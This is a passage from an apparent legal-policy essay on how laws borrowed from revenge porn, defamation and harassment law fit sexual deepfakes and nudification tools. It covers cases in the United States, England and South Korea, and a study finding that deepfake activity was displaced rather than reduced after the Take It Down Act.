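Whether officials act on the wrong assumptions is harder to establish, because a mismatch does little damage if they notice it, and they often do. Virginia's legislators redefined the victim so that the law covered face swaps, and Congress left the expectation of privacy out of its offence for digital forgeries. The most convincing evidence that officials miss a mismatch is wording that has outlived its purpose. A New York civil provision covers fabricated images but requires that the image "was taken"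 in private, and Minnesota's nudification ban uses a list of body parts from a law on unwanted touching. The old assumption is in the text, so there is no need to guess what the drafters were thinking. Bennett Moses observes a similar tendency in judge-made law, where a new thing can end up in an old category before anyone has thought through the consequences.

Few comparisons exist to show whether a rule written for the new harm would have worked better than a borrowed one. This lack of evidence gives people who think existing law is adequate their best argument.

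### The argument for general law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, and then pass laws they would usually have been better off without. One of his examples is the elevator. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had an assistant cut the rope to show that his safety brake would hold. Even so, a department store that installed a passenger elevator in 1857 removed it because customers refused to use it.

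Courts dealt with elevator accidents under the ordinary rule that people must take reasonable care. Legislators added special rules, such as a Minnesota law that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people and a New York law that barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Courts still use the reasonable-care rule, but those statutes are now of only historical interest.

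The comparison is a little unfair, since some of the early statutes also required safety clutches and automatic doors. Dickinson's main objection, however, is to the legislative process rather than to bad safety standards. He argues that legislators cannot know enough about how people will use a new technology, that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and that a statute is hard to repeal once legislators' guesses turn out wrong. He therefore wants legal change to be rare, modest and general.

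Dickinson applies this to chatbots that defame people. He points out that defamation law has never required a human author who meant the words. In 1983 a Georgia court held a telephone company liable because its directory had printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". In his view, a chatbot's maker is liable if a defective design caused the false statement, or if the maker learned of the statement and kept publishing it. He admits that it can be hard to find anyone at fault when an AI system causes an accident, but replies that courts already have several ways to handle this, such as presuming carelessness when that kind of accident rarely happens without it.

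Much of the evidence on fabricated images supports Dickinson. The statutes that fit worst were mostly special ones. Revenge porn laws were a response to new technology, and they became outdated because drafters wrote them with one kind of offender in mind. Dickinson also lists New Hampshire's deepfake felony among laws that assume legislators know more than they do, and a jury acquitted the first person charged under it.

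But general laws have failed too. The forgery Act did not cover what the Prestel hackers did, despite its broad wording, and defamation law offers little to the woman in example A, whose fake nude carries a label. By contrast, the telephone act is a special statute about one machine-made nuisance, and it has lasted because its elements, an artificial voice and a household that did not consent, describe the intrusion itself. Whether a law is general seems to matter less than whether its elements describe the injury or only the usual way of causing it.

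Dickinson's argument is also stronger for civil law than for crime. His three examples are defamatory chatbots, accidents involving AI systems and websites designed to trick customers. In all three, injured people could already sue under some older rule. Judges can extend such rules case by case, but they generally cannot invent crimes. Before England had an offence that covered sexual deepfakes, a police officer who took a complaint seriously might have had no crime to charge.

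### Harassment law and the Grok images

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, makes a narrower case for existing law in *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco*. ITIF accepts that pictures of women in bikinis can cause serious harm without meeting the federal definition of an intimate image. But it argues that the police can often use harassment and cyberstalking laws, and that American civil rights law already covers harassment at work and in schools. It cites recent French convictions for online harassment as proof that such laws work when the authorities prioritize them.

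ITIF is right about some offenders. James Strahler, the first man convicted under the Take It Down Act, also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking. But harassment is another borrowed category, and its usual offender pursues his victim. ITIF describes people who use the images "to intimidate, humiliate, or target others", which is the same motive the revenge porn laws require. The federal cyberstalking offence also requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts. Someone who asks Grok once for a picture of a colleague in a bikini, to amuse his friends, may meet neither requirement.

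The point about schools is more promising. Civil rights law applies to how the school responds, so it does not depend on proving what a 13-year-old boy intended. At Sixth Ward Middle School in Louisiana, the school's response most needed examining.

ITIF argues that existing law should not protect a company whose chatbot itself generates an image and posts it publicly, and that the company should be responsible for whether the image is legal. It also wants payment processors, advertisers and hosting companies to refuse business from nudification services. Neither proposal relies on prosecuting users one at a time.

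### Wording that avoids naming the technology

ITIF also recommends technology-neutral rules, which target a harm regardless of the tool that caused it. It argues that a law about AI can create loopholes for harms done either with AI or without it. New Hampshire's felony has such a loophole, an exemption for skilled mimics.

Bennett Moses agrees that neutral wording can treat existing technologies fairly, but doubts that it can protect a statute against future ones. In her example, a law requires every car to have anti-lock brakes. This is unfair to other brakes that work equally well, so the drafter instead requires every car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. A later car might stop slowly but have a radar that warns the driver much earlier, so it would break the law even though it may be just as safe. The drafter could keep making the wording more general until the law requires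 everybody to act so as to preserve human life. That rule would cover any future invention, but car makers could not tell what it required.

Drafters of laws on intimate images face the same trade-off between clarity and breadth. A rule against publishing a private photograph taken by an ex-partner is clear but narrow. A rule against violating another person's sexual autonomy would cover almost every case, but people could hardly know in advance what it prohibited. England's offence of creating a "purported intimate image" falls between the two. Bennett Moses advises drafters to choose the most general wording that still gives people usable instructions, and to avoid words that match the targeted conduct only by accident.

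Technology-neutral wording was not enough in Virginia. The state's revenge porn law already covered images created "by any means whatsoever", so it did not matter which tool made them. Legislators still had to amend the law in 2019, because it protected "another person" without defining "person", and a face swap shows parts of two people.

The word "creator" has become ambiguous in a similar way. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) reviewed 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that several punish creation without making clear who counts as the creator. The word once meant the person holding the camera or using the editing software. It could now mean the person who typed the request, the company running the app or the developer of the model.

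Bennett Moses therefore trusts institutions more than the wording of laws. She wants legislators to set broad goals, specialist agencies to fill in and update the details, judges to interpret rules by their purpose, and law reform bodies to look for assumptions that a new technology has undermined. The Federal Communications Commission's quick ruling on AI voices is a good example of this approach. But her argument dates from 2007, when American courts usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Criminal courts also have less freedom to follow a law's purpose, since a defendant is entitled to rely on its words.

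### Free speech as a rival explanation

American drafters have a constitutional reason to borrow categories, apart from any careless thinking. The First Amendment allows governments to punish a few kinds of speech, including obscenity, defamation, fraud and child pornography. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court refused to create another category by weighing the value of speech against its harm. A legislator who wants a law restricting speech to survive a court challenge is therefore safer writing it as a version of one of the existing categories.

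Congress turned to obscenity law for virtual child pornography because the Supreme Court had ruled out the category that fitted better. That choice later defeated the possession charge in *Anderegg*. If most borrowing happened this way, the poor fit would come from the need to write laws that survive constitutional challenge, and better thinking about categories would not remove it.

England offers a rough test of whether American free speech law is the main reason legislators borrow categories, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. England's 2015 sharing offence had the same faults as many American laws, which suggests that it is not. But Parliament had removed those faults by 2024, whereas New York's legislators kept their motive requirement when they updated their law.

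Free speech law therefore seems to explain slow repairs in the United States better than it explains the original borrowing, but it does not explain all of the delay. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a revenge porn law that had no motive requirement, so American drafters have had at least one tested model since then. Free speech law also does not explain the leftover privacy condition in New York's civil claim.

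### Policing before deepfakes

Police may also have handled these cases badly because they already handled sexual offences badly. The Canadian officers who often did not see sharing intimate images as sexual violence were talking about real images. Such officers already had reasons they considered sufficient to dismiss a complaint, and a fabricated image gives them another.

South Korea has the longest record of this. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) traces digital sexual violence there through four periods, beginning in the 1990s with intimate pictures shared on early computer networks. Next came hidden cameras in public places, and then chat rooms on the messaging service Telegram where members extorted sexual material from women. The fourth period, of deepfakes, came to public attention in 2024, when journalists exposed Telegram rooms where people made sexual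 images of women and girls they knew. The victims came from more than 500 schools.

That September, 6,000 women protested in Seoul. They accused legislators of failing to pass effective laws, judges of handing out light sentences and the police of not wanting to investigate. Women had made similar complaints at rallies against hidden cameras in 2018. Those recordings were real, and the victims had never posed for them or sent them to anybody. The police therefore had no reason to question whether the images were authentic, and the stereotype of a jilted boyfriend sharing intimate pictures didn't apply, but the protesters still thought the response was poor.

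This is evidence of what protesters believed, not a measurement of police conduct, but it still suggests that a response can be bad without a borrowed category. The Louisiana case suggests that an offence that fits the harm can help officers who are willing to act. A good statute and a willing police force probably each achieve little without the other.

### When scale changes the harm

A third possibility is that the number of images matters more than their legal classification. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) distinguish two meanings of the claim that a technology operates at scale. Scale can mean "more", where a thousand acts cause roughly a thousand times the harm of one, or "different", where an activity has new effects once there is enough of it. One of their examples of the second is vaccination, which stops a disease from spreading easily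 only when enough people are immune.

They describe three mistakes that lawmakers make when they treat a difference in kind as a difference in quantity. Their main examples concern privacy and surveillance, but the same mistakes are easy to find in responses to nudification tools.

A recognition failure occurs when lawmakers look at single instances and miss a harm that appears only when the instances are taken together. A school dealing with one boy and one picture may see a cruel prank. But when any classmate can do the same to any girl with a photograph online, even girls nobody has targeted have a reason to stay out of the yearbook. Ding and colleagues describe victims who withdraw from the internet for fear of harassment, though evidence about girls who withdraw before anyone targets them would support the point better.

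A framing failure occurs when the first description of a problem limits the solutions people consider. If the problem is described as a harmful image of one person, the natural remedy is to remove the image when that person complains, which is how the Take It Down Act's removal duty works. Ding and colleagues instead map 11 kinds of technology that contribute to fabricated nudes, including training data, app stores, search engines and payment processors. Most of these never come up in a case about one image. Training data affects who can be targeted, for example. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women.

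The remaining mistake is intervention failure, in which lawmakers act too late or against the wrong people. McKenna and Hartzog compare the timing to judging when an avocado is ripe, because it always seems too early until it is too late. The nudification app DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users in 2019. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools took effect seven years later, when a general-purpose chatbot could already do the same thing.

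The distinction fits nudification less well than it fits vaccination. A single fake nude can badly hurt a woman, so a large part of the harm is "more". McKenna and Hartzog accept that scale sometimes reduces the need for law, because people adapt. ITIF expects some of the shock and stigma to fade as fake images become familiar, but cites no evidence that this is happening.

The scale of the harm is partly a competing explanation for the distorted responses, but it also illustrates the problem with borrowed categories. Revenge porn and defamation law both assume one wrongdoer and one victim, and that assumption fails when cheap tools let many people harm many victims. Even a perfectly drafted offence against the individuals who make the material would therefore leave most of the problem in place. A rule that fit the harm would also have to cover the companies that supply the tools.

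### Whether fitted rules do better

The best evidence that a better rule can reduce harm is that losses fell after Britain made banks refund scam victims. That rule did not mention AI or voices. It probably worked because it moved the cost to firms that could prevent some of the fraud.

In the experiment with copyright complaints on X, a badly fitting category backed by a penalty worked better than a well-fitting policy without one, which makes it harder to blame the borrowed categories alone.

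*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) is the most direct test of a law on fabricated images. It covers two events. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made its enactment almost certain. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off.

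The researchers counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. These were 4chan, an anonymous forum with a board for adult requests, and two sites they called Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. For each section that carried fabricated images, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of the site's other pornographic sections whose post counts had followed the same path before the two events. They used it to estimate how many posts the section would have had without the events.

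To judge whether a gap between forecast and reality was unusual, they repeated the forecast for each of the other sections as though the events had affected it. The p-value in the table is the share of sections whose forecast broke down at least as badly. It can't be smaller than one divided by the number of sections, so the minimum for 4chan, with only ten sections, was 0.1.

| Section | Weekly count | Average gap from the forecast | p-value |
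|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100, the lowest possible |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037, the lowest possible |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037, the lowest possible |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020, the lowest possible |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018, the lowest possible |
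| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity rose in most sections and did not fall significantly in any. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites rather than suppressing it.

Displacement from MrDeepfakes probably cannot account for the whole rise. The site had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained more than 700 a week above its forecast. Unless MrDeepfakes was far busier at the end, much of the growth came from somewhere else. One obvious source is the software, which became better and easier to use throughout 2025. The comparison sections were mostly ordinary pornography, so they would not have shown a late surge of interest in AI. Website B's "AI-generated" label could also include pictures of people who don't exist.

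Timing is another problem. Activity on Website A began to diverge from its forecast in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The study suggests that users may have anticipated the act or reacted to a British deadline for online platforms. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, which makes its later path harder to interpret. The law and the closure also came so close together that the study cannot separate their effects.

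The study is therefore good evidence that passing the Take It Down Act did not quickly deter people. It is much weaker evidence of what enforcement would do, because the platforms' duty to remove images began only in May 2026, after the study had ended, and the first person convicted under the act was sentenced that September.

Some of the researchers' findings bear on categories. They read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board and classed 86.1% as requests for fabricated sexual images. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The Take It Down Act punishes publishing an image or threatening to, so asking for a fake of a coworker is not in itself an offence under it, though England's 2025 act covers such requests. Notice and takedown also relies on the material staying where the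 complainant found it, but 4chan deletes its threads within days, so a removal request may arrive after the image has gone and other users have saved it.

Better legal drafting would not help with Website A, whose operators appear to ignore all removal requests and whose hosting records point to Belize. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with what followed a 2018 American law against online sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements shut within weeks, and within months the advertisements had multiplied on foreign sites.

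South Korea has had an offence specifically for fabricated images for longer than most countries. In 2020 its National Assembly made it a crime to fabricate a sexual image of a real person, with a maximum of five years in prison. The law did not prevent the practice from spreading through schools, as the Telegram scandal showed four years later. But it only partly fitted the harm. Like the early American laws, it treated making an image as a step towards sharing it, so prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute it.

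Within weeks of the September 2024 protest, the National Assembly removed that requirement, raised the maximum to seven years and made it a crime to possess or knowingly watch such images. This was close to the protesters' chanted demand that the state punish "creators, distributors, and viewers alike". The new law also goes further than English law, which does not punish an adult for just having a deepfake of another adult.

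Police recorded far more deepfake offences in 2024 than in 2023, but that increase cannot show whether the law is working. A wider offence gives police more crimes to record, publicity encourages victims to come forward, and the police had promised a crackdown. An annual survey with the same questions for students would be a better guide, because it would also count victims who never went to the police.
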